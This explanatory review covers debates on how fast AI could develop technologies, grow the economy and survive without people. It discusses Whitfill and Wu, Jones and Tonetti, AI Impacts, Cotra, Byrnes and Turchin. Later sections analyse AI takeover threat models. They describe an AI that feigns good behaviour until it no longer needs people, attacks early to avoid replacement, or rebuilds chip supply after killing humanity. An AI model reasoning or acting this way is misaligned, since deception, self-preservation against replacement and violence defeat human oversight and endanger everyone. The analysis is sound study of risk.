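Neither case shows how long it would take to develop something as ambitious as a nanofactory. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) argues that almost nobody has tried to find out. Researchers have thought carefully about how capable AI systems might become, but much less about how hard it would be for those systems to develop specific technologies, even though Cotra, for example, expects a civilisation of superhuman AIs to invent molecular nanotechnology within a year or two.

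Epoch AI proposes a three-step method. The first step is to choose a technology and define it precisely, such as a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and send the copies onward. The second is to state assumptions about the AI workers, including their number, how fast they think and what physical equipment they control. The third is to estimate how long they would take, or what resources they would need. Researchers can then vary the assumptions and see how much the estimate changes. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, a study of solar power built with robot labour.

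Epoch AI answers the objection that such forecasts are guesswork by pointing out that some have worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Epoch AI admits that it chose successes to make the point and that a list of failures might look much worse. Tsiolkovsky also showed only that space travel was possible. Critics who argue that experiments are a bottleneck want to know how long a technology would take to develop, which is harder to predict.

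To reason about minds much cleverer than ours, which may seem impossible to model, Epoch AI suggests starting with a billion AIs that each match top human experts at almost every cognitive task. If these AIs could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. If they could not, a superintelligence still might, but their failure would show which extra abilities the proponents' case depends on.

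Each side meets this standard only in part. titotal defines a technology and describes the obstacles, but bases the 60-year figure on human researchers working at their present rate. Yudkowsky and Soares assume a superintelligence and give it less than a week, but in the passages Lee quotes, they do not say which experiments it would run in that time or how it could do without them.

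## Economic bottlenecks and slow adoption

Economists make a separate bottleneck argument, which applies even to work that requires no experiments. Most useful work combines many tasks, so speeding up some of them helps only until the others become the limit. If a robot could cook any dish in a second, a restaurant could still serve meals only as fast as its waiters could carry them. Economists call these limiting tasks "weak links".

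### The weak-link model

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in a 2019 paper. They stressed that bottlenecks could restrain growth, but noted that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Tonetti extend the model and fit it to about 70 years of American data.

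A short formula contains the main idea:

Y = [aA^r + (1 − a)B^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, A is the amount of AI labour, and B is the amount of some input that stays scarce, such as human labour. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of AI labour, and *r* sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert *r* into the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − r). The scarce input limits output when this elasticity is below 1, but enough AI labour can make up for the shortage when it is above 1.

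Suppose *a* is 0.5, B is 1 and A starts at 1, so output is also 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2A/(A + 1). Multiplying AI labour by 100 then raises output to about 1.98, and output stays below 2 however much AI labour is added. At an elasticity of 2, *r* is 0.5, and the same increase raises output to (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)², or about 30.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the AI labour | With 100 times | With unlimited AI labour |
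|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | no limit |

Much of the dispute is therefore about the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. They cite a survey of earlier research that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can switch a task from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

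They also point out that a chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that people spend a smaller part of their income on it even though they use far more, which is the pattern a low elasticity would produce.

This is good evidence about machines that can do some tasks and not others, but weaker evidence about AI that keeps learning new tasks, because then the weight *a* changes too. At an elasticity of 0.5, output with unlimited AI labour is B/(1 − a). If the weight on the scarce input falls from a half to a tenth, the ceiling rises from 2B to 10B, and if it falls to a hundredth, the ceiling rises to 100B. The real increase could be larger, since people who no longer do the automated tasks can help with the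 others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this spread of automation in a model of AI research, where tasks are complements but each 1% advance in technology shrinks the share that only humans can do by a fixed percentage.

The other big disagreement is therefore over how fast automation will happen. In a draft they warn is preliminary, Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Infinite incomes are impossible in a real economy, but the result shows that growth can become explosive even when weak links constrain it strongly, once machines have taken over the last of them.

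Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the cautious side's fastest scenario, and predicts at least 30% by then, expecting automation to come sooner. Even at 13% a year, an economy doubles in less than six years, so the cautious scenario describes a fairly short delay. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the gap between economists and AI optimists to their views on weak links.

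### Chips and the speed of AI research

Chips may be a weak link in AI research itself. A company could run a million AI researchers and still have to test their ideas on a limited number of chips. If chips and researchers are complements, AI could not improve itself very quickly without more hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing power can replace researchers (the elasticity of substitution) from AI companies' past choices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. A company that could easily substitute one for the other would have shifted heavily towards computing power, while a company that needed them in fixed proportions would have barely changed its mix, so the size of the shift gives the elasticity.

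They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and got two opposite answers. When they compared researchers with raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. They then compared researchers with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models, since experiments need more computing power as models grow. The elasticity was then −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. In the worked example above, a hundredfold increase in AI labour would multiply output by about 35 under the first estimate, but would not increase it at all if the elasticity were zero.

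The data cannot show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. A later estimate for the same company and year attributes 90% of research and development computing to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Definitions may explain part of the difference, but the ratio is still too uncertain to be a reliable basis for the estimates. This uncertainty matters most for the second estimate, which Whitfill and Wu say could be badly wrong, because the assumption holds the number of large experiments constant from year to year.

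Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call those findings inconclusive, although Whitfill and Wu are among the paper's nine authors. The paper asks a different question, which is whether AI research is close to speeding up without any more people or chips. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Let *c* be the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when its algorithms improve by 1%, and let *d* be the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when AI becomes 1% more capable. Let *s* be the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is low if the easy ideas have gone. Progress keeps accelerating by itself if

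s + c × d > 1.

With illustrative values of 0.3 for *s*, 0.5 for *c* and 0.8 for *d*, the total is 0.7 and the acceleration dies out. Cunningham and colleagues test the real case with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that the loop sustains itself only if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain since coding agents arrived is about 9% per point, which is not yet enough.

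That 9% is a rough estimate based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report, and the paper finds signs that the figure has been rising. The estimate doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. It is also compatible with METR's later finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic, because AI can make research much faster without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining.

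Cunningham and colleagues also show how a burst of progress can stall. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, then stops falling until AI can improve the other process too.

### More code, but not much more software

Programming allows a test of weak links in ordinary work, because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used a matched event study, which compares how people's work changes after they start using a tool with how it changes among similar people who have not started. Commits, which are saved changes to code, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines, 140% when interactive agents were added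 and 180% with agents that work alone.

Releases of finished software rose much less, by 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort, even lower than the value Jones and Tonetti assume. Four large app marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but total app use did not increase.

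This is the best direct evidence for weak links in current AI work, but each measure has problems. Developers choose when to adopt a tool, and matching cannot remove every difference between those who do and those who don't. A commit can be a new feature or a corrected typo, so some of the 180% may be trivial. Total app use is also limited by the time people can spend on their phones, and would be even if AI could do every programmer's job.

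Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found a similar gap with another method. They trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million commits, and estimated that AI writes 29% of the Python functions produced in the United States. They estimated that this raised code contributions by 3.6%.

Review is one likely weak link, since a human colleague traditionally reads new code before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a company under a "2x" productivity mandate and tests whether lenient review let more faulty AI code through. The study checks whether the author of each accepted batch of code submitted a bug fix within a week. Fixes followed AI-written batches 5.3 percentage points more often than other batches by the same author in the same month. But new features also followed AI-written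 batches more often, which suggests that these programmers were simply busier. After adjusting for this, the difference in fixes was 0.3 points and could easily be chance. The study describes the result as suggestive because it had no record of which files each fix changed.

Many people skip human review altogether. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared AI-written and human-written submissions within the same GitHub projects. Most of the AI-written ones received no review, and other AI agents did most of the reviews that took place. Some of that code may have been too unimportant to check. Still, people can remove the bottleneck of human review by choosing to skip it, which they can't do with a shortage of chips.

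### Why adoption might take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They divide technological change into four stages: inventing a method, turning it into a product, getting individuals and firms to adopt it, and diffusion, the wider social process by which a technology comes into common use. Each stage has its own speed limit, so fast progress in invention does not carry over to diffusion. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganised the work.

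Their strongest evidence comes from uses where mistakes are dangerous. They reviewed about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, to make decisions about them. Most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. A tool from the health software company Epic shows why caution makes sense. It seemed accurate at predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when Epic tested it. But in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases, because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

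Caution also slows learning. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades to improve through a similar cycle, because each round put cars on real roads and developers had to expand the trials slowly to keep them safe. Much of the knowledge in organisations is also tacit, meaning that workers learn it by doing and never write it down, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

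Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, outside dangerous work, counts of users exaggerate adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their later clarification, adds that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they still have to change how they work.

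These figures predate the coding agents that Demirer and colleagues studied, and programmers have changed their habits quickly since. This suggests that the speed of adoption varies a great deal with how much harm a mistake does and how easily people can undo it, though it doesn't refute a prediction about hospitals and courts. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects to the historical comparison, arguing that effects can start gradually and then speed up, so a slow start doesn't show that AI will follow the path of earlier technologies.

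Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it repeatedly improves itself. They do not expect such self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because the limits they describe lie outside the AI system.

### The case for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reply to many of these arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They ask whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, and examine nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation.

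Their positive argument is that growth would speed up if AI could do people's jobs. A richer economy can build more machines, but it cannot quickly produce more workers, so the shortage of people holds growth back. With AI that can do those jobs, the economy could invest its extra output in more AI workers, which would produce still more output and new ideas that make everyone more productive. How fast factories and robots could copy themselves in practice is a separate question that depends on what each industry has to buy from the others.

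Erdil and Besiroglu judge most of the objections unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They find such growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but think nobody should be very confident of it. They list regulation and physical bottlenecks among the open questions.

Weak-link economists and their critics both accept that full automation could transform growth. They disagree about how soon it will come and how much can happen before then. Aghion, Jones and Jones allow for explosive growth once AI automates everything, and in Jones and Tonetti's model growth explodes only once the last human tasks are automated.

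Erdil and Besiroglu also wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an attack on Yudkowsky and Soares, with a third author. So someone can reject economic bottlenecks and still doubt that AI will kill everyone. Accepting the bottlenecks doesn't rule out catastrophe either, because a very dangerous AI can exist in a slow-growing economy.

### From a slow economy to a safe one

An economic bottleneck makes people safer only if the dangerous activity is subject to it. A limit on total output does not limit what one actor can do with a small share of that output. In an economy that produces $100 trillion a year, 0.01% is $10 billion, whether the economy is growing at 2% or 30%.

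A single actor can also escape a shortage that the whole economy cannot. The world may have a limited number of skilled technicians, for example, but one well-funded project can hire them away from other work. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, an actor who obtains ten times as much of the scarce input raises its ceiling from 2 to 20. Critics can fairly answer that a weapons project has weak links of its own, but they then have to identify the weak links in that particular project, which they can't do from growth statistics.

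Weak links may even make an attack worse. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that they slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damage to one link can badly harm the whole chain. His example is a criminal who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In the formula, if both inputs again start at 1 and an attacker destroys 90% of input B, output falls by 57% at an elasticity of 2 and by 82% at an elasticity of 0.5. The same low elasticity that protects against runaway growth therefore makes sabotage more damaging. The formula leaves out backups and repairs, which could make the loss much smaller, and does not estimate how likely such an attack is.

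The evidence on slow adoption similarly doesn't cover every kind of user. Hospitals adopt AI slowly because they answer to regulators, can be sued and must avoid mistakes. A criminal who sends a million fraudulent emails answers to no regulator and can profit even if nearly all of them fail. AI companies can use their own models before anyone else can. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay, so it provides no evidence about armies. Armies have slow purchasing rules, but they also fear that a rival will adopt first.

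An AI ability can be dangerous without being useful across the economy. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at easily checked tasks while growth hardly changes. Breaking into computers is one of those tasks, because an attacker knows at once whether an attempt has worked. In the paper's model, one company's rising revenue can also pay for more chips without general economic growth.

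Narayanan and Kapoor do make one argument that leads directly from adoption to safety. They say that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has performed well in minor ones, so an AI that took its orders dangerously literally would fail long before it was trusted with anything important. This is reasonable for a system that gets its power from the jobs people give it. It is less reassuring about one that takes access without permission, as the AI agents that hacked into companies in July 2026 did, or one that behaves well only until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix.

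Their wider case for safety does not rest on slow adoption. In a later clarification, they say that their economic and safety arguments "don't overlap much" and that readers can accept one without the other. The safety arguments are mainly about keeping control of AI, including how capability turns into power and how well society can withstand attacks. Slow adoption matters most if an AI needs a large part of the economy to work for it, for instance to replace the people who run power stations, mines and chip factories.

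## The argument that AI cannot survive without people

AI systems run on machines that people build, power and repair. Some critics conclude that an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. They accept that a superintelligence might be able to kill everyone, but argue that one with plans for the future would have good reason not to.

### The argument and its weakest premise

AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, makes this argument in reply to a 2022 essay by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict. Its argument has five premises.

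1. An AI with long-term goals has to keep running in order to achieve them.
2. To keep running, it needs data centres with electricity, repairs and new chips.
3. People supply all of these.
4. An AI could not be confident of doing those people's jobs until it had practised them.
5. People would notice it practising.

If all five are true, an AI that killed everyone without practising first would risk its goals by relying on skills it had never tried. AI Impacts calls this a potential "murder-suicide". If the AI did practise first, people would have a warning.

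The third premise is true today. People run the power stations, make the spare parts and replace the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run most AI models. By AI Impacts' figure, these chips last about five to seven years. The fourth premise is also plausible. AI Impacts points out that robots with hands as good as ours would not be enough, because most people have good hands and still find the particular skills hard to learn. AI Impacts' post appears on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" is transformative AI), and one reader there doubts that people have any knowledge that such an AI could not recreate. The reader may be right, but an AI whose power supply was failing would have to recreate that knowledge quickly.

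The fifth premise is the weakest. AI Impacts argues that people could spot an AI running a chip factory far more easily than they could spot one lying about its goals. This is a good reason to think a secret factory would fail. But an AI may not need a secret factory, because companies want to automate their factories and will pay for systems that can do it. People would notice the automation and welcome it, so they would be warned only if they saw ordinary automation as a sign of danger.

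People might also notice a danger and still be unable to stop it. A commenter on *One does not simply replace the humans*, another LessWrong post, suggests that self-copying nanomachines could spread too widely for people to suppress, even if they were noticed early. That reply depends on a technology that may not be possible.

A commenter at AI Impacts objects that the post never looks at the problem from the AI's side and so misses partial solutions. The commenter suggests asking what the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company could do to help an AI keep running without people. Buying spare chips and installing a private power supply, for example, would look like ordinary business decisions. These steps wouldn't make an AI independent, but they would give it more time.

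Yudkowsky can also reply that the AI in his scenario would no longer need people. In his best-known version, the AI has built molecular machines that can copy themselves, and these would replace human industry as well as kill people. The AI Impacts argument is therefore strongest if such machines are impossible or take a long time to develop, and titotal's evidence about the slow progress of nanotechnology supports the critics on this point.

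### What it takes to make a chip

Chips are probably the hardest thing for an AI to replace. Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 states that the Dutch company is the world's only manufacturer of EUV machines. ASML has more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers. One supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT, is its only source of lenses and mirrors, and ASML says that it would effectively go out of business if Zeiss could not produce them for a long period.

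To make EUV light, a laser has to hit 50,000 tiny drops of tin every second inside a vacuum, according to TRUMPF, which makes the laser. Photonics Online (2025) reports that TRUMPF's newest version has more than 450,000 parts and weighs over 20 tons. Even with a working EUV machine, an AI would still have to coat, bake and etch each layer of the chip. Turning a silicon wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months. ASML adds that engineers with the right expertise are scarce and that it can rarely hire them from other industries.

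*The Silicon Leash*, a post on a personal blog, argues that because of this supply chain, a superintelligence would need human chipmakers for at least 10 to 20 years. It also argues that a superintelligence that seized control by force would lose the tacit knowledge of engineers who stopped cooperating.

That conclusion is about the most advanced chips, and an AI that only wanted to survive could use worse ones. ASML's report suggests that less advanced chips are much easier to make. Older kinds of lithography machine still print most of the layers in chips, and ASML has two main competitors in that market, Canon and Nikon. ASML also says that using several suppliers for a part is often "economically impractical", so it may still be possible. The present supply chain makes the best chips at a price customers will pay, so it is a poor guide to how small an industry could be and still make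 usable chips.

Old machines need maintenance, however. ASML says that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, including nearly all of the PAS 5500, a model from the early 1990s. To keep that model running until at least 2035, the company has had to redesign the machine's electronics, because the original components are obsolete, suppliers are ending their support and the engineers who understand the machines are retiring. This is good evidence that chipmaking equipment can last for decades, but only with skilled people to maintain it.

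### When AI would no longer need people

Cotra, who thinks AI might take over the world, accepts much of the claim that AI depends on people. Her full definition of self-sufficient AI, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, covers the AI systems and their chips, power supply, factories and robots, and requires that the AIs be able to keep copying themselves indefinitely without people. She says that AIs would have to reach this point before killing the last person, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us." She thinks they will more likely than not reach it within ten years.

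Her definition depends both on how capable the AI is and on what machines people have installed. Suppose an AI could run a power station with robots, but the owners had never bought any and still employed people. If everyone died, the AI might not be able to install robots before the power failed. It would not count as self-sufficient, although Cotra accepts that it might find a way to survive. She also expects a period in which AI and robots do most of the work and nobody can tell whether the few remaining people are essential. An AI considering an attack might not be able to tell either, which would give a cautious one a reason to wait.

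Alexey Turchin reaches a similar conclusion in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. He describes how an AI could kill everyone and survive even if neither nanotechnology nor extreme superintelligence is possible. The AI would first gain control of one country through human figureheads. It would then build robots there that build more robots, before attacking the rest of the world.

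Turchin thinks that chip factories would be the main difficulty and guesses that the building stage might take about a year. He gives no calculation, and the guess is hard to reconcile with his view that the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the present world economy. He also admits that hiding the construction could be difficult and that the AI would be most vulnerable to attack during this stage. His scenario shows that the proponents' case does not need nanotechnology, but without it the AI loses much of the secrecy and speed that made Yudkowsky's version frightening.

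An AI also would not need to meet Cotra's standard by the day it attacked. It could kill everyone before it was self-sufficient and still survive if it became self-sufficient before its existing machines wore out.

### How long the existing chips would last

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much time an AI would have. Suppose that chips last six years on average, the middle of AI Impacts' range, and that the same fraction of the surviving chips fails every year. The share still working after *t* years is then

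e^(−*t*/6).

After one year about 85% of the chips would still work, after five years 43%, and after ten years 19%. The ten-year figure would be 14% if the chips lasted five years on average, and 24% if they lasted seven.

The AI would not necessarily need all of them. If it can get by with a share *m* of the original chips, and the average life is *L* years, it has

*L* × ln(1/*m*)

years in which to start making new ones. The table shows the result for an average life of six years and for one of 20 years, in case chips last much longer than AI Impacts thinks.

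| Share of chips the AI needs | Years available if chips last 6 years on average | Years available if they last 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 4 | 14 |
| A tenth | 14 | 46 |
| A hundredth | 28 | 92 |

The number of chips the AI needs therefore matters as much as how long they last. An AI that needed half the world's chips would have about four years to rebuild the chip industry, while one that could think well enough with a hundredth of them would have almost three decades.

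Besides starting production, the AI would have to replace chips as fast as they failed. If chips lasted six years on average, it would lose about a sixth of its stock each year. An AI with six million chips would therefore have to make a million a year to maintain its stock, while one with 60,000 would have to make 10,000. A small AI population would be easier to sustain, but it would have less computing power for working out how to make chips.

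Real chips may fail faster as they age than the model assumes, which would leave fewer working after 20 or 30 years. But the model also underestimates how long chips can last, because it treats a working life of six years as the average time to failure, and data centres often replace working chips when better ones are available. An AI that could not get new chips would presumably run its old ones gently and keep them clean and cool.

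The larger problem is electricity, because chips can't run without it. The times in the table apply only to chips that still have power after the attack. If the grid failed and only 1% of chips had their own power supply, an AI that needed 1% of all chips would have no time to spare. *Extinction Attacks*, an essay on the same question, estimates that an AI would have to take over power generation within hours or days, but could take weeks, months or a few years to replace other kinds of human work.

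### Robots, solar panels and salvaged chips

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued with a critic about whether an AI could survive without people, in the comments on his essay "Foom and Doom". The critic said an AI could not sustain itself without modern industry, because its robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months.

Byrnes asked the critic to imagine that everyone has died and only one AI remains, about as clever as John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each chip runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scavenged parts and repair one another. The growing population of AIs would need a long time to get a full chip supply chain running, but with no people left to interfere, it would have until its machines wore out.

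He also argued that the AI could make chips much more simply than people do. It could draw circuits with electron beams, which he says give finer detail than EUV light and use machines that are far easier to build. Drawing circuits this way is very slow, so no company would use it for mass production, but an AI with plenty of land and no customers could make up for the slow speed by filling warehouses with millions of the machines.

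The critic replied that the power stations would fail within weeks or months and that the grid would probably collapse within days. Byrnes pointed out that he had included solar panels for this reason. The critic had missed that detail and conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild the supply chain, "painfully and slowly", and would therefore be an existential threat if it were misaligned.

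The critic had given up a good deal, though not everything, because Byrnes's example assumes several things that neither of them had shown. The evidence for the main claims varies widely:

- **The grid would fail quickly.** The critic's links for this went to two Reddit comments, one of them from a forum about surviving zombies. The conclusion is still plausible, since power stations need fuel and staff, but the exact timing is a guess.
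- **Panels and chips would last for decades.** Solar panels do run for many years with little attention, so Byrnes has practical experience on his side here. His claim that GPUs also last for decades conflicts with AI Impacts' figure of five to seven years, and records of how chips fail in old data centres would be the way to settle it.
- **Cheap robots could do the work.** Byrnes says that students have built robots for $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. People controlled those robots remotely, so they show that cheap hardware can do useful jobs, but not that an AI could control it well enough to repair another robot.
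- **One chip would be enough.** This is an assumption about future AI. The critic expects the first very powerful systems to need far more computing power, and an AI that needed thousands of linked chips could not start again from one rooftop.
- **A simple chip industry would work.** Electron beams are a real technology. ASML sells machines that use them to inspect chips, and describes the method as slow but very precise, which fits Byrnes's account of the trade-off. But easier printing would not remove the other steps in making a chip, and neither Byrnes nor the critic names anyone who has built an industry like the one he describes.

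The difficulty of powering an AI depends heavily on how many chips it needs. As a rough calculation, suppose that a chip and its cooling system use one kilowatt, and that solar panels produce the equivalent of four hours at full output each day. Running the chip around the clock takes 24 kilowatt-hours a day, so it needs six kilowatts of panels, about the size of a large household installation, plus batteries for the night. An AI that needed 10,000 chips would need 60 megawatts of panels, a substantial solar farm with its own cables and equipment to maintain. It could reduce the problem by switching off at night.

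Before conceding, the critic had guessed that an AI that attacked before automating the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to rebuild. If that were right, the AI would not survive, because even if chips lasted 20 years on average, only about three in ten million would still work after 300 years. The guess is no better supported than Byrnes's confidence that the AI would succeed, and whether the argument holds depends almost entirely on who is closer to the truth.

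Byrnes's example therefore shows that a surviving AI might recover, but not that it could count on doing so. This difference is important for the AI Impacts argument because an AI with long-term goals would take a huge risk by relying on two robots and a solar panel, and would do much better to wait until it had a tested industry.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument is strong against one scenario, in which a patient AI with long-term goals kills everyone soon after it becomes powerful, while people still run the power stations and chip factories. Such an AI would have to be confident that it could replace those workers, and it is hard to see how it could be confident without having tried.

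However, an AI could delay an attack until it no longer needed people. *Extinction Attacks* suggests that it might behave well for decades while people handed over more and more work, strike a deal with them, or pursue its goals in secret on a small scale, and it could still attack later. The essay proposes keeping human workers in the AI supply chain and data centres connected to national grids, so that an attack would stay risky for the AI, but companies have a strong financial reason to do the opposite. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, and each step would weaken the protection.

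Depending on people does not rule out an AI takeover either. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly control the world while still relying on people for important physical work, and Turchin agrees that an AI could rule without robots if it forced people to work for it.

An AI's dependence on people also does not protect everyone, so even if it is a sound argument against extinction, it may be a weak one against mass death. If an AI needed ten million workers, a number chosen only for illustration, that would be about one person in 800. It would be hard for the AI to kill everyone else and keep the right workers alive, fed and willing to cooperate, but its dependence on those workers would give it no reason to value the other lives.

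Even an AI that cares about its future might attack early if waiting looked worse. Suppose it expects its developers to replace it next month, and estimates that its chance of achieving its goals is 5% if it does nothing and 20% if it attacks and tries to rebuild. Attacking would probably lead to its destruction but would still be the better option. AI Impacts describes killing everyone without a tested replacement for them as an unacceptable risk to the AI's future, which assumes that the AI has a reasonably secure future to lose.

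Finally, an AI might not care whether it survives, or might misjudge what it needs. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power or kill everyone. This is a fair answer to the usual argument that a misaligned AI would kill people to secure its own plans, but it doesn't cover an AI that follows a murderous person's instructions or causes a disaster by mistake. AI Impacts acknowledges that some people kill others and then themselves, and that an AI might do the same.

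A LessWrong commenter on the AI Impacts post illustrates how a mistake might happen by imagining a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 program whose creator told it to destroy humanity. Without thinking far ahead, the new system hacks its way into control of a large share of the world's computers, communications and power, and does enormous harm. Later it needs maintenance and tries to contact the right people, but no one is there and the phones no longer work, so eventually it breaks down too.

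## How fast machines could build their own supply chain

An AI that meant to do without people would first need machines that could mine, build, repair and generate power on their own. How long that took would depend on when robots become good enough for the work and how fast robots and factories could then multiply. Researchers who have estimated the rate of growth think machine industry could double roughly every year, and they call such rapid growth an industrial explosion. Most of the disagreement is about when robots will be good enough, which is much harder to estimate.

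### A doubling every year

The most detailed calculation is in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Binder assumes that AI can do all the thinking that human workers do, a level of ability often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that no other technology improves. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. His method has five steps.

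1. Take the 398 industries in the tables, and record what each one uses up to make a dollar of output.
2. Add the buildings and machines that each industry needs, and how fast they wear out.
3. Remove the human workers, and charge each industry for the robots and computing power that replace them.
4. Put all output back into production, so that nobody consumes anything.
5. Find the mix of industries that can grow fastest while still supplying one another.

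A single-industry example with invented numbers shows how this produces a growth rate. Suppose each unit of capital, meaning buildings and machines, yields 0.8 units a year after the cost of materials and energy, and 0.1 units wear out each year. If the whole yield becomes new capital, the stock grows by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per unit a year, continuously compounded. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the growth rate, or 0.69/0.7, which is about one year.

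The same example shows why real economies grow so much more slowly. If people consumed four fifths of the yield, only 0.16 units would go back into production. After wear, capital would grow by 6% a year and take more than 11 years to double. Binder (2026) says in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people do consume about four fifths of what they produce. He argues that an automated economy could reinvest far more because, as Erdil and Besiroglu also point out, it could make its own workers.

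With many industries, the sum becomes an equation for the whole list of outputs, *x*:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

*Ax* is what the industries use up, *Dx* replaces worn-out capital, and *gBx* is the new capital they need to grow at rate *g*. Solving for *g* gives the rate at which all the industries can expand together indefinitely. Machinery makes up about 17% of output in this fastest-growing economy, compared with 1% in the American economy today, and most consumer goods and services disappear.

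Binder adds the complications one at a time. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times, in years.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as now | Plants staffed day and night | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Plus construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
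| Plus some consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

He expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, with a doubling time of about 9 to 14 months before accounting for consumption. The last row depends on how much people choose to save, which can't be determined from the tables.

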